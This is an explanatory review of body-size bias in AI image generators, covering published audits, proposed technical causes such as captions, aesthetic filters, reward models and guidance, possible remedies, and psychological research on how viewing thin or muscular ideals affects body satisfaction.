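A prompt word can change who appears as well as how heavy they are. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompts using positive attributes produced 61% women, while those using negative attributes produced 90% men. Flux-1's "Republican" images showed only older white men, all of them overweight. The model may associate that political label with weight, or it may associate the label with older men and older men with larger bodies. An auditor could distinguish these explanations by keeping the sex and age in the prompt fixed and changing only the political label.

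Wiegand and colleagues did adjust for such differences when they compared the weight of patients with 15 stigmatised conditions. People of colour looked heavier than white people in Bing and Meta Imagine, but lighter in Midjourney. These differences were small, with race accounting for roughly 2% of the remaining variation in weight in Bing and less than 1% in Meta Imagine and Midjourney. The paper does not report a significant difference for Firefly.

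The same paper reports that women looked heavier than men in Bing and Meta Imagine but lighter in Midjourney. The first two results may reflect a copying error, because the printed test statistics for weight are identical to those for age. The evidence on sex is therefore weak, apart from the Toronto finding that men are more muscular. Warren and colleagues did not analyse weight by sex, race or culture, but other researchers could do so using their published images.

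Age may matter more than sex or race. In the Toronto study, all of the women and 93.3% of the men looked young, and none of the 300 people had wrinkles or was bald. Some of the apparent bias toward thin bodies is therefore probably a bias toward young people. But age alone couldn't explain a complete absence of larger bodies, since many young adults are fat.

### What about newer generators?

No published audit seems to count body sizes in OpenAI's GPT Image, Google's Gemini image models or current video generators, though a small or very recent one may exist. Balestri's 2026 audit covered GPT Image and Gemini but did not measure body size. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, made 1,344 portraits with DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion SDXL in spring 2025. They coded sex, smiling, head tilt and how much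 of the picture the face filled, but not body size.

*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* came closest to filling the gap. It generated 5,984 images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and another recent model, F-Lite, using prompts that began "A full length realistic photo of". Three people rated each of 1,200 images on eight questions about traits such as skin tone, age and sexualisation, but none of the questions asked about body size. A similar study could add one with little extra work.

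Audits of gender suggest that newer models could differ in their default bodies because they default to different sexes. Weinmann and colleagues found that the prompt "person" produced women more often than "competent person" did, and Balestri found opposite gender defaults in GPT Image and Gemini. If generators still show women as thin and men as muscular, the sex they produce for a neutral prompt largely determines which body ideal a user sees. Two generators could then depict each sex the same way and still have very different default bodies. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

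The older results may no longer apply, because developers have changed their training data, filters and prompt rewriting, and any of these changes could make the default body larger or smaller. Flux-1 is about two years newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5. When prompted with attributes, it produced more overweight people and more underweight people than the older model, so newer models don't necessarily shift in one direction.

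### Comparing the audits

The most consistent result is that image generators produce too few fat people. Four separate research teams found this, and between them they covered images of whole bodies and of faces, and prompts about character, illness and sport. Most exceptions come from the two models that Porikli and Porikli tested, and from DALL·E 3 when the prompt suggested overindulgence.

It is much less certain that image generators overrepresent extremely thin people. Underweight people made up 24% of the total in DALL·E 3 and 20–40% for attributes in Flux-1, but only 1–7% of the patients in the medical audit and almost none of the people in most Stable Diffusion 1.5 groups. "Slim to average, and rarely fat" fits the combined results better than "underweight". The finding that men are muscular by default comes from a single research group, whose two studies used the same three platforms.

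The audits show a clear gap in body size between generated people and the general population. None of them compares generated people with those in the advertisements, stock photographs and social media posts that generated pictures might replace, so they don't show whether generated people are thinner than people in existing media.

| Audit | Generators | Prompts and sample | Coding of bodies | Main result |
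|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | DALL·E 3 | 40 character adjectives; 4,000 images | Four raters, scale of 1 to 10 | 24.4% underweight, 3.4% overweight or obese; no fat people for positive words |
| *The thinness of GenAI* | Nine free generators | With and without a request for a larger body; 649 images | Qualitative visual analysis | No fat or disabled people unless requested |
| *The ‘Ideal’ Body According to AI* | Midjourney, DALL·E, Stable Diffusion | Athletes and non-athletes; 48 images | Body fat and muscularity | Low or very low body fat in 100% of athletes and 95.6% of non-athletes |
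| Thibodeau and colleagues | Midjourney, DALL·E, Stable Diffusion | Male and female bodies, athletes; 300 images | Body fat and muscularity | 87.5% of women thin; 68.4% of men lean, 54.2% muscular; no larger bodies |
| Porikli and Porikli | Stable Diffusion 1.5, Flux-1 | 160 topics; over 16,000 images | Underweight, average or overweight | Overweight share from 0% to 100%, usually higher for negative attributes and actions |
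| Wiegand and colleagues | Firefly, Bing, Meta Imagine, Midjourney (2024 versions) | Faces of patients with 29 conditions; 9,060 images | Two raters, three weight categories | 3–5% overweight, 88–96% normal weight |

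## Why do generators favour these bodies, and can the default be changed?

No published experiment seems to have traced the thin default to a particular stage of a model's development. Researchers have proposed causes at every stage, from the photographs developers collect to the settings they use when generating a picture. They have tested some of these causes on gender, race or facial attractiveness, but a 2026 attempt to test body size directly failed for technical reasons. Explanations for the thin default are therefore mostly inferred from research on other traits.

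### Photographs and captions

Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.86 billion captioned images from the web. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, examined 1.2 billion of them. About 36% of these came from 25 web domains, most of which were shops, stock-photo agencies or web hosts. Shops and agencies tend to hire slim models, so the people in their pictures are probably thinner than the public, but Taylor's team did not count body sizes. Fernández de Caleya Vázquez and Garrido-Merchán (2024), in *A Taxonomy of the Biases of the Images*, attribute thin, athletic defaults to training data but did not test this explanation.

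Captions could make the skew worse. LAION took its captions from alt text, the short descriptions that website owners attach to images. People tend to leave out of descriptions what they take for granted. Taylor and colleagues suggest that captions may not mention that someone is white, because whiteness is an "unmarked" category. Slimness may be unmarked too, so a shop might caption a photograph of a slim woman "woman in a red dress" and one of a larger woman "plus-size woman in a red dress".

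Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 pictures of women show larger women, and ten of those 20 have captions that include "plus-size". No caption mentions slimness. The other 90 captions don't mention size, and only ten of them (11%) belong to pictures of larger women. A model that learned these captions perfectly would produce larger women 11% of the time for "a woman", even though they make up 20% of the pictures. *A Friendly Face* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2023) describes the general process as the model having to "fill in the blanks" with associations from its training data.

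Better captions might help. OpenAI considered web captions noisy and inaccurate, so it trained DALL·E 3 on detailed captions written by another model. Those captions would reduce the imbalance if they described everyone's body size, but not if they described it only for fat people.

### Filtering for beauty

Many developers have filtered their training images with the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small model that learned from people's ratings to estimate how appealing an image is. Of the images in the LAION-5B dataset with English captions, about 1.2 billion score at least 4.5, but only about 625,000 score 6.5 or more. Researchers often use this top group to fine-tune generators.

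Taylor and colleagues found that images whose captions mention women are more likely to pass the 6.5 threshold, while those that mention men or LGBTQ+ people are more likely to fail it. A filter for beauty can therefore change which people a model learns from, but it is unclear whether this one favours thin people. The ratings behind the predictor came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. Leonardo Impett, who studies machine learning in the arts, says in the University of Cambridge's *Eyes wide shut* that the most-liked pictures in an early photo-rating collection were landscapes and animals, with "virtually no people". If the predictor's training ratings were similar, they contained little direct information about which bodies people like.

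Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tried to test directly whether scoring models prefer certain body sizes. Xu made the torsos in 54 generated pictures of people up to 20% narrower or wider, then scored the results with four models, including the LAION predictor. Three of the four gave lower scores to both the narrowed and the widened bodies. The drop matched how badly the edit had distorted the picture, and Xu's measure of body width barely responded to the edits. Xu concludes that this method can't measure a preference for a body type. The scorers may still have one, and researchers could look for it using simulated people, whose bodies they can change before rendering the picture.

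### Tuning on human preferences

After the main training, developers often tune a generator towards pictures that people like. Typically, raters see two pictures made from the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to score pictures by predicting these choices, and developers adjust the generator to produce pictures that score higher. If raters tend to choose the picture with the better-looking person, the generator will learn to produce good-looking people even when the prompt doesn't mention looks.

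Part of this process is well supported for faces. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) scored images of faces with five reward models, using the caption "a photo of a face". In four of them, more attractive faces tended to score higher. The link was weakest in the fifth, ImageReward, and disappeared there when a language model wrote the caption. The paper's explanation, which is plausible, is that the instructions for ImageReward's raters put less emphasis on personal or aesthetic taste.

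*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) tested the effect of optimising pictures for these scores. Optimising for one reward model, PickScore, increased the rate of sexual content by an average of 19% for female subjects and 7% for male ones. After optimisation for two other models, software classed more than 80% of the pictures of Black people as showing white people. This is the best experimental evidence that preference scores can change who appears in a picture. It makes a similar effect on body size plausible, but the results concern race and sexualisation, and optimising individual pictures may have stronger effects than ordinary tuning.

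### Guidance and amplification

The last possible cause is a setting called guidance. At each step in turning noise into a picture, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference between them. Higher guidance makes the pictures fit the prompt more closely but also look more alike.

A simple model shows how favouring typical pictures could make a minority almost disappear. The figures are illustrative. Suppose 20% of the training images for a prompt show larger bodies, so the odds are 1 to 4. A sampler that copied the training data would also show them 20% of the time. Now suppose it favours typical images by raising the odds to a power *k*. If *p* is the share in the training data, the share in the output is:

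*q* = *p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

| Sampler | Odds of a larger body | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the data (*k* = 1) | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Squares the odds (*k* = 2) | 1 to 16 | 5.9% |
| Cubes the odds (*k* = 3) | 1 to 64 | 1.5% |
| Always picks the most typical body | none | 0% |

Small effects can also compound. In the caption example, the odds of a larger body for "a woman" had fallen to 1 to 8 before sampling. Squaring those odds gives 1 to 64, so larger women would go from one in five training pictures to about one in 65 generated ones.

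Real guidance is more complicated than this formula. In theory, it favours features that distinguish pictures matching the prompt from pictures in general, so it would reduce the share of larger bodies only if the prompt's words were especially associated with slim ones. That is likely for "a fashion model" but much less certain for "a person". Anyone with an open model could test this by running the same prompt at several guidance settings and comparing the share of larger bodies.

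Most evidence on amplification concerns gender. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2.3 million images that five models generated from 3,217 gender-neutral prompts. Many prompts produced almost entirely one sex. Women made up about 3% of the people mowing lawns and 88% of those caring for babies. The paper also cites an earlier finding that generated workers are more divided by sex than the real American workforce, along with evidence that such amplification may come from the way researchers word their prompts. The caption example shows how that could happen, since comparing 11% of outputs with 20% of training pictures looks like amplification even though the model has reproduced its captions exactly.

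Users of some generators also add a "negative prompt", a list of things for guidance to push the picture away from. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* quotes a recommended list for one realistic image model that includes "ugly", "bad proportions" and "gross proportions". Such lists are partly meant to prevent extra limbs and mangled hands, but if the model associates these words with fatness, they will remove fat people too. The study did not use negative prompts for its own images, so this is only a proposed cause.

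### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI acknowledged in its October 2023 system card that DALL·E 3 defaulted to conventional beauty, and that such models could perpetuate "unrealistic beauty benchmarks" and foster dissatisfaction and "potential body image distress". The section on body image contains no measurements and no remedy. For unwanted sexual images, by contrast, OpenAI described several countermeasures and tested how well they worked.

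Outsiders can't easily find the cause, because developers publish little about how they make their models. Taylor and colleagues note that Stability AI describes the data for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a 2024 model, only in general terms such as "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". Midjourney had not released the details of its system when Fraser and colleagues tested it in October 2022. Developers do publish some advice for users. In May 2025, Freepik's guide to its F-Lite model suggested a negative prompt that included "distorted proportions" and "bad anatomy".

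### Does asking for a larger body work?

The simplest remedy is to specify body size in the prompt. Sobey told The Good Robot that she gave the nine generators 20 prompts, nine generic (such as "a person eating") and 11 about fat people. Some generators rejected the word "fat" but accepted "obese", which many fat people find more offensive.

The generators could produce fat people when asked, but the images were worse. *The thinness of GenAI* reports that images from larger-body prompts had more mistakes and anomalies, and fewer positive facial expressions, than images from prompts that didn't specify a body size. Some of the larger-body images also broke the generators' own content rules. Sobey described topless white men, extra chins, bodies split down the middle and rolls of fat that looked like worms.

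A shortage of training pictures might explain the errors, since models generally draw rare things less well. The sad faces are harder to explain this way. They might come from the kinds of pictures in which fat people appear online, such as photographs in news stories about obesity or "before" photographs in diet advertisements. Neither explanation has direct experimental support.

Users sometimes have to emphasise body size in the prompt to get the bodies they want. For *Creating and validating photorealistic AI-generated facial expression stimuli for emotion research*, researchers wanted thin, middle-weight and very fat people showing the same emotions. Their software let them increase the influence of each part of the prompt by giving it a number. They gave the body-weight term 2.9, the highest number in the prompt, and the direction the person faced 2. Perhaps the body-weight term tended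 to have too little effect at lower values, although the researchers may simply have wanted very obvious differences.

### Changing what happens by default

Explicit prompts help only users who think to mention body size, so most proposed remedies change the system instead. Rewriting prompts takes the least work because developers don't have to retrain the image model. OpenAI scored six versions of its rewriting system on how closely they followed its idea of good behaviour. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the improved ones 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step to the improved instructions raised the score to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched with the version that scored 64.0 because of trade-offs involving speed and user experience.

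Rewriting also had side effects. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to things that weren't human. In one test, describing a guitarist as Asian also made the violinist beside him look Asian. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* published what appeared to be the rewriting instructions, including one to make captions "as diverse as possible", although OpenAI had not confirmed the text. The system that Warren and colleagues audited still produced hardly any fat people. Increasing diversity in race and gender doesn't automatically increase diversity in size, so developers would probably have to mention size explicitly. The rewritten prompts would then produce the same errors that Sobey found.

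Developers can also change the training data. OpenAI found that its filter for sexual images had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. It loosened the broad filter, added narrower ones, and reported that this reduced the model's bias against generating women. Adjusting the data for body size would require labels for millions of pictures, and software for estimating body size is least accurate for heavy bodies.

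Adding more pictures may not be enough either unless the captions change too. In the caption example, 20 more photographs captioned "plus-size woman" would give the model more examples to learn from for prompts that ask for a plus-size woman. But the 90 plain captions would stay the same, so the default for "a woman" could stay at 11%.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, for instance on a smaller, balanced set of pictures. Developers could also change the preference data. The ImageReward result suggests that an easy first step would be to ask raters to judge whether a picture fits its prompt rather than whether they like it. Nobody seems to have tested whether that would produce more varied bodies.

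Steering guides the image during generation without changing the model. OpenAI used it to reduce sexual images that users hadn't asked for. When a classifier flagged a picture, the system ran the prompt again and used the classifier to push each step away from sexual content. On prompts chosen to provoke unrequested sexual images, the rate of these images fell to 0.7%. In principle, a developer could use the same method to push some pictures towards larger bodies, given a classifier that recognised them reliably.

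Other methods correct the output without retraining the generator. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) works with embeddings, the lists of numbers a model converts text into, and *FairImagen* (2025) also corrects bias after training. *Strike a POSE* (2026) focuses on how generators depict gender. Such methods may need new tests before anyone relies on them for body size.

### What should the default be?

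A developer who could set the default precisely would still have to choose a target. One option is to match the population. In Fordham University's *Fatphobia is fueled by AI-created images, study finds*, Warren argues that the current skew could portray fat people as outliers and promote thinness that few people can reach. Matching the population would answer that objection, but developers, like auditors, would have to choose which population. OpenAI faced this problem with race and gender. It extended DALL·E 2 to reflect the diversity of the world's population, then admitted in the DALL·E 3 card that its defaults might not match "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region".

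Another option is variety for its own sake. Fraser and colleagues describe two strategies from earlier work for prompts that leave a trait open. In "ambiguity in, diversity out", the system produces a set of pictures that covers the possibilities. In "ambiguity in, ambiguity out", the picture leaves the trait unclear too. The generators they tested seldom produced ambiguous pictures. At most 11% of a generator's images left gender, skin colour or age unclear to any rater, though the prompts asked for portraits, which made ambiguity difficult. Body size is easier to hide than age, since a picture can show only a face or a heavy coat, but hiding it would leave fat people as invisible as they are now. Diversity is limited in a different way, because a user who generates a single picture sees only one body.

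The third possible target is what the user probably wants, and the case for leaving defaults alone is based on it. Raters tend to choose attractive people, users can ask for something else, and a company that secretly changes prompts is overriding its customers. OpenAI conceded that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning and may not suit individual users. Supporters could add that a generator is a tool for making pictures, and that nobody expects the people in a stock-photo agency's pictures to be representative of the population.

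One weakness of this argument is that asking for a different body doesn't work equally well for everyone. A user who wants a cheerful fat person in a realistic photograph may get a refusal, a cartoon or a malformed body. Ratings are also an imperfect guide to what users want. Someone who prefers the prettier of two pictures in a rating task might still want ordinary-looking patients for a hospital leaflet. The default isn't neutral even if developers leave it alone, because they chose the filters, raters and guidance settings that may have produced it.

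The objection to secret rewriting is harder to answer, but developers can address much of it by showing users the rewritten prompt and letting them turn rewriting off. They could also follow any body size the user gives and vary it only when the prompt doesn't specify one. Fixing errors in pictures of larger people should be the least controversial step, because it would give users what they asked for under any of the three targets.

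## What happens just after people view idealised bodies?

A thin default can harm viewers' body image only if seeing thin bodies, rather than other bodies, changes how people feel about their own. Psychologists began testing this long before image generators existed, usually by showing young women photographs and asking them immediately afterwards how satisfied they were with their bodies. On average, women who have just looked at thin or very toned models are slightly less satisfied than women who have looked at something else, though the size of the difference depends partly on what the comparison group saw.

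### The standard experiment

In *Adverse Effects of the Media Portrayed Thin-Ideal on Women*, Stice and Shaw (1994) randomly assigned 157 female undergraduates to look at magazine pictures showing ultra-thin models, average-sized models or no models. After three minutes, the students answered questions about their mood, their bodies and how far they endorsed the thin ideal. Those who had seen the ultra-thin models reported more depression, stress, guilt, shame and insecurity, and less satisfaction with their bodies.

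Stice and Shaw also found that students with worse moods and more body dissatisfaction had more symptoms of bulimia. This finding is a correlation, because they randomised only which pictures the students saw. The symptoms may have caused the bad feelings, and three minutes of looking at magazine pictures is unlikely to have caused the symptoms.

Many later experiments measure body satisfaction both before and after participants see the pictures. This makes small changes easier to detect, but it does not replace a control group. In *Does Exposure to Thin Ideal Bodies Increase Self-Disgust?* (Rabarbari, Ascione and colleagues, 2026), 59 young women in Barcelona looked at 15 photographs of thin women for ten seconds each. Their average body satisfaction fell from 5.82 to 5.47 on a nine-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, and they felt more disgust at their stomachs and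 hips. But all the participants saw thin women, so there was no control group. They also knew the study's aims and had to respond to statements such as "This woman is thinner than me". The researchers call their results upper-bound estimates of the immediate reaction.

Before-and-after studies can also report effect sizes that look larger than they are. In *TikTok fitspiration and fitness ideal internalisation* (2025), 274 people watched fitness videos, and their average score fell from 53.4 to 50.0, which the paper reports as *d* = 0.44. Scores varied between people with a standard deviation of about 21, so in the usual sense of *d* the drop is only 0.16. The higher figure comes from dividing by the spread of the individual changes, which is much narrower. (It is also unclear what fell. The text gives these scores for body satisfaction, and the table gives them for self-esteem.)

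### How large is the average effect?

Researchers have averaged the effect sizes from these studies in several meta-analyses. Groesz and colleagues covered experiments with thin models in the mass media. Grabe and colleagues combined experiments with surveys of women's media use. Hausenblas, Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *Media Effects of Experimental Presentation of the Ideal Physique*, included only laboratory experiments that had a control group and measured people before and after viewing. McComb and colleagues (2023) pooled social media experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure*. The newest synthesis seems to be Valerie Gruest and Nathan Walter's work on fitspiration, which their publisher announced in *‘Fitspiration’ posts may do more harm than good for young adults* (2026).

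| Synthesis | Studies pooled | Average effect of idealised bodies (minus means worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Groesz and colleagues | 25 experiments | Worse body image than after average-size models, plus-size models or objects |
| Grabe and colleagues | 77 experiments and surveys | *d* = −0.28 for body dissatisfaction, −0.39 for internalisation, −0.30 for eating behaviours and beliefs |
| Hausenblas and colleagues | 33 experiments | Small effects on mood and self-esteem; moderate effects on body dissatisfaction and depression in high-risk viewers |
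| McComb and colleagues | 48 articles on experiments, 7,679 people | *g* = −0.31 for body image, about −0.2 for self-esteem, mental health and well-being |
| Gruest and Walter | 26 experiments, 6,111 people | More social comparison, poorer body image, worse mood, stronger diet and exercise motivation |

Grabe and colleagues' figures are the hardest to interpret as effects of media because they include surveys. McComb and colleagues give the clearest estimate for pictures on social media. An effect of 0.31 would be a difference of about 0.4 points out of nine on the scale from the Barcelona study. This figure is not corrected for publication bias, and most of the experiments measured responses within minutes.

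The agreement between the syntheses is weaker evidence than it seems, because the older ones probably share many experiments, as do the two on social media. Results also vary between single experiments. *Impact on women's body satisfaction of exposure to postpartum imagery* (2025) reports no change in body satisfaction in any of three groups, each with about 100 women. Perhaps viewers don't see pictures of women after childbirth as an ideal to live up to. The experiment could also have missed a real effect by chance. If researchers compare two groups of 100 only after viewing, they will miss a true effect of 0.31 about four times in ten.

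At the other extreme, Nicole Hawkins reports a very large effect in an article for Center for Change, an American treatment centre for eating disorders. Hawkins had 145 college women look at 40 magazine pictures over 30 minutes. Assuming equal group sizes, the difference in body dissatisfaction between the thin-model group and the control group works out to roughly *d* = 1.1. The long viewing time may have contributed to this, and so may the questionnaire the women filled in about each picture, which Hawkins developed partly to strengthen the contrast between the two conditions.

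Hawkins also found that women with eating disorders reacted more strongly than the others, although the study included only about 20 women with eating disorders. This fits the larger effects that Hausenblas and colleagues found in high-risk viewers, and Ferguson's claim that thin-ideal media affects only some people.

### Thin compared with what?

Many experiments compare idealised bodies with landscapes, travel photographs or household objects. This tests what happens when people see thin bodies instead of no bodies. A developer who changes a generator's default replaces thin bodies with other bodies, so the more relevant test compares thin models with average or larger ones. The two tests are related:

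(thin vs average) = (thin vs landscape) − (average vs landscape)

If average bodies have no effect on viewers, both tests give the same result. If pictures of any person make viewers think about their own looks and feel worse, the landscape test overstates the benefit of changing the default. If average bodies make viewers feel better, the landscape test understates it.

Moreno-Padilla and Delgado-Rodríguez (2025), in *Self-comparison with influencers but not general Instagram use*, report an experiment that allows both comparisons, though with plus-size rather than average women. The 327 Spanish students used their own phones to view sets of 15 pictures of thin, fit or plus-size women, or neutral objects, with each picture shown for six seconds. They also saw pictures of food, which helped hide the study's purpose. After each set, they rated their body satisfaction from 1 to 10.

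Compared with pictures of the neutral objects, pictures of thin women lowered viewers' satisfaction by 0.85 points and pictures of fit women lowered it by 0.77. Pictures of plus-size women raised it by 0.63. The gap between the thin and plus-size pictures was 1.48 points, and over 40% of it came from the rise in satisfaction after viewing the plus-size pictures.

The paper reports this gap as *d* = 1.45, far larger than the effects in the meta-analyses. Every student saw every set, and the calculation leaves out stable differences between students, which makes *d* larger. If the standard deviation of ratings across students were two points, which is only a guess, the same gap would be about 0.74, which is still large. Seeing all the body types in turn may also have sharpened the contrast between them.

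Moreno-Padilla and Delgado-Rodríguez attribute the benefit from plus-size pictures to downward comparison, in which a viewer feels better because she thinks she looks better than the person in the picture. Only 70 of the 327 students were overweight or obese, so the average doesn't show whether fat viewers felt better too. If they did, it might have been for a different reason, such as seeing someone like themselves.

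McComb and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the Spanish result. Across all their outcomes, the effect of seeing people whom viewers would consider better off than themselves was −0.27 when the control group saw neutral content, but −0.16 when it saw people whom viewers would consider worse off. If seeing worse-off people made viewers feel better, the second effect should have been stronger. One possible reason is that looking at people of any kind makes viewers judge themselves. Another is that the two figures come from different sets of experiments, which also differ in their pictures and questionnaires. McComb and colleagues left out experiments that only compared idealised people with somewhat less idealised ones, so their average effect is a poor guide to what would happen if image generators changed their default from thin bodies to average ones.

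Changing only the body size in a picture isolates its effect more cleanly. According to Newswise's *Images of Thin Female Bodies Result in Viewer Body Dissatisfaction*, the psychologist Patricia Owen used software to make thin fashion models in photographs look average-sized, keeping their hair, faces and clothes the same. Half of the students saw the thin versions and half saw the average-sized ones, and Owen concluded that the thin bodies caused dissatisfaction. *No association between body dissatisfaction and attentional bias towards lower-weight bodies* cites earlier work by the same researchers, in which people who repeatedly saw lower-weight bodies were less satisfied with their own than people who saw higher-weight ones.

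The meta-analysis *Impact of body-positive social media content on body image perception* found that body-positive posts, which show varied bodies and encourage people to accept their own, improve body satisfaction. However, many of these posts come with encouraging captions, which a generated picture of a larger person would not have. The Spanish experiment avoided this problem by showing pictures without text.

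Together, these studies suggest that viewers would feel somewhat better about their bodies just after seeing average or larger people than after seeing thin ones. The effect of a realistic default is less certain, because a generator that matched the population would produce a mix of sizes, including some thin people, whereas these experiments mostly show one size at a time.

### Why would a picture have this effect?

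One explanation is upward appearance comparison, in which the viewer decides that she falls short of the model and feels worse. She could instead see the model as someone like herself and feel inspired, which is the aim of fitspiration posts. McComb and colleagues conclude from their negative averages that feeling worse is the usual response, but note that their meta-analysis did not directly examine how much people compared themselves.

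Ladwig, Schönhals and colleagues (2025), in *Upward comparison predicts an increase in state body dissatisfaction after fitspiration exposure*, found that viewers who made more upward comparisons had a larger increase in body dissatisfaction, as the social comparison explanation predicts. This doesn't show that comparison caused the dissatisfaction, since a viewer who starts to feel bad about her body may then compare herself more. Researchers can test the explanation more strictly by randomly telling some viewers to compare themselves with the models and others to judge something else, such as the lighting.

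The Spanish experiment offers a different kind of support. Thin pictures lowered satisfaction more among students who often compared themselves with influencers, and plus-size pictures raised it more. A general tendency to feel bad about one's body would not easily explain the larger increase after plus-size pictures. How much the students used Instagram made no clear difference. However, they answered the questions about influencers after seeing the pictures, which could have affected their answers.

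There is much less evidence that seeing idealised bodies immediately makes people internalise the thin ideal. Stice and Shaw measured endorsement of the ideal but do not list it among the effects of seeing thin models. In Hawkins's experiment, women who had seen thin models reported *less* internalisation than the control group. Hawkins suggests they were reluctant to admit admiring an ideal that had just made them feel bad, which is possible but hard to check.

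Internalisation may take longer than one session. *Body talk and the internalization of the ideal body image* surveyed Japanese students twice, four weeks apart. Women who reported seeing more thin-ideal images at the start had internalised the ideal more by the second survey, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting level. The researchers didn't assign the images, so something else about these women could explain the change. Women who have already internalised the ideal before an experiment might also be more vulnerable to the images. Groesz and colleagues found larger effects in women whose concerns about thinness were easy to trigger.

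The third proposed mechanism is self-objectification, seeing oneself as an object for others to look at. In *The impact of appearance-focussed social media and self-objectification on mood* (Jones, Pasternak and Heerey, 2026), 323 women and feminine-presenting people at a Canadian university each watched 20 short TikTok videos. Four were thinspiration (posts that promote extreme thinness), four were fitspiration and four were body-positive. The other eight showed no bodies; four were cheerful, such as funny animal clips, and four were neutral, such as clips of painting or pouring cement.

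After each video, participants rated how much it made them think about what they liked about their bodies, what they disliked about their bodies, and their skills. Jones and colleagues averaged the two body ratings and subtracted the skills rating, giving a score from −4 to 4. Compared with the cheerful videos, thinspiration raised this score by 1.24 points, body-positive videos by 0.98 and fitspiration by 0.43.

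Mood followed a different pattern. Thinspiration and fitspiration made people feel worse than the neutral videos did, while body-positive videos made them feel better. Participants who focused more on their looks during the body-positive videos also improved more in mood, so thinking about one's appearance doesn't always feel bad, at least in the short term.

The study did not measure body satisfaction, so it can't show whether self-objectification explains the effects in the meta-analyses. Asking about bodies after each of 20 videos also made the topic obvious. The study took place in 2022 and 2023, and the analysis covers fewer than half of the 685 people who originally agreed to take part. Jones and colleagues removed the rest, including men and people who finished too fast or left too many questions blank.

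The changes a developer should make depend on which mechanism is at work. If comparison is the main cause, larger default bodies should help, but clothing and pose may also matter if self-objectification plays a part. Most of the generated women in the Toronto audit wore revealing clothes, and a generator that dressed and posed larger women the same way would still draw attention to their bodies.

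### Men, adolescents and viewers outside the West

Experiments with men usually show muscular models instead of thin ones. McComb and colleagues found no significant difference between the sexes, and Gruest and Walter report that the effects of fitspiration were broadly similar across gender, age and BMI. But both syntheses include far more women than men (75% of participants in the first were women), so they could easily miss a moderate difference.

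Seeing muscular models lowered men's body satisfaction in several social media experiments, but not in all of them. Seeing very thin models sometimes made men more satisfied with their own muscles, which makes sense if men compare themselves with a muscular ideal rather than a thin one. The evidence is weaker for men than for women, because fewer studies show that image generators default to muscular bodies and fewer show that such bodies affect viewers.

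Adolescents might be more sensitive than adults. Groesz and colleagues found larger effects in participants under 19, whereas McComb and colleagues found age made no difference. The newer result is weak evidence against the older one because few of its participants were adolescents. Participants in the social media experiments averaged 22 years old, and the fitspiration synthesis covers only people aged 18 to 33. Experiments on social media have therefore hardly tested adolescents, the age group parents and schools tend to worry about most.

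Most of the evidence also comes from Western countries. The experiments that Gruest and Walter pooled were run in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Ireland, Italy and New Zealand. *Rethinking fitspiration in social media* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2026) is a rare test from mainland China. The researchers assigned 414 female students to look at ten pictures of thinspiration, fitspiration or scenery, for at least 30 seconds each. The pictures of women came from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, and the researchers blurred the faces so that only the bodies would matter.

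The students then rated how much they appreciated their bodies, on a scale from 10 to 50. After adjustment for starting scores, the average was 39.1 in the scenery group, 37.0 in the fitspiration group and 32.6 in the thinspiration group. Compared with scenery, fitspiration lowered scores by about 0.28 standard deviations of the starting scores, close to the usual average, and thinspiration lowered them by about 0.86. Song and colleagues suggest that thin models prompt more comparison because Chinese beauty standards favour slenderness over muscle.

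That explanation is plausible, but the fitspiration group already scored 3.7 points higher than the scenery group before anyone saw a picture. Random assignment alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand experiments, so something may have gone wrong with the assignment or the data. Adjusting for starting scores corrects for this gap but not for other differences between the groups. The experiment also had no group that saw average-sized women, so it can't show whether Chinese viewers would feel better if the people in the pictures were less thin.

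## How well do these experiments hold up to replication and bias checks?

The best-known sceptic of this research is the American psychologist Christopher Ferguson. His 2013 review, *In the eye of the beholder*, covered 204 studies and found little evidence that idealised bodies affect men and only minimal effects on most women. Effects were larger in women who already disliked their bodies. There were also signs of publication bias, meaning that positive results get published more often than null ones. *Have You Taken the A4 Challenge?* (Jackson, Ye and colleagues, 2021) gives the review's correlations as 0.07 for women overall and 0.26 for dissatisfied women. These correspond to a *d* of about 0.14 and 0.54. As a rough illustration, the overall figure is what you would get if a quarter of women reacted as strongly as the dissatisfied group and the rest didn't react. In a 2018 review, *The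 devil wears Stata*, Ferguson again concluded that the media has little influence on most women's body image.

### The sceptics' argument

In their 2011 paper, Ferguson and colleagues accept that the media has some effect but say that psychologists have exaggerated it. They argue that if thin images make women unhappy with their bodies, seeing more of them should make women unhappier. Yet two early meta-analyses found that longer exposure tended to produce smaller effects. Holmstrom, who carried out one of them in 2004, concluded that thin images, like "images of homes and gardens", have no effect. This is a reasonable objection, but experiments with longer exposure may differ in other ways. A long film clip, for instance, also has a plot to distract viewers from the actors' bodies.

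Ferguson and colleagues give an evolutionary reason for their emphasis on peers. Women compete with one another for partners, so a woman has more reason to measure herself against rivals she meets than against models, and social conditions that intensify this competition make women less satisfied with their bodies. They also point out that African American women report seeing more media than white women but are less prone to body dissatisfaction. (That is weaker evidence than it seems if Black women are less likely to compare themselves with white models.)

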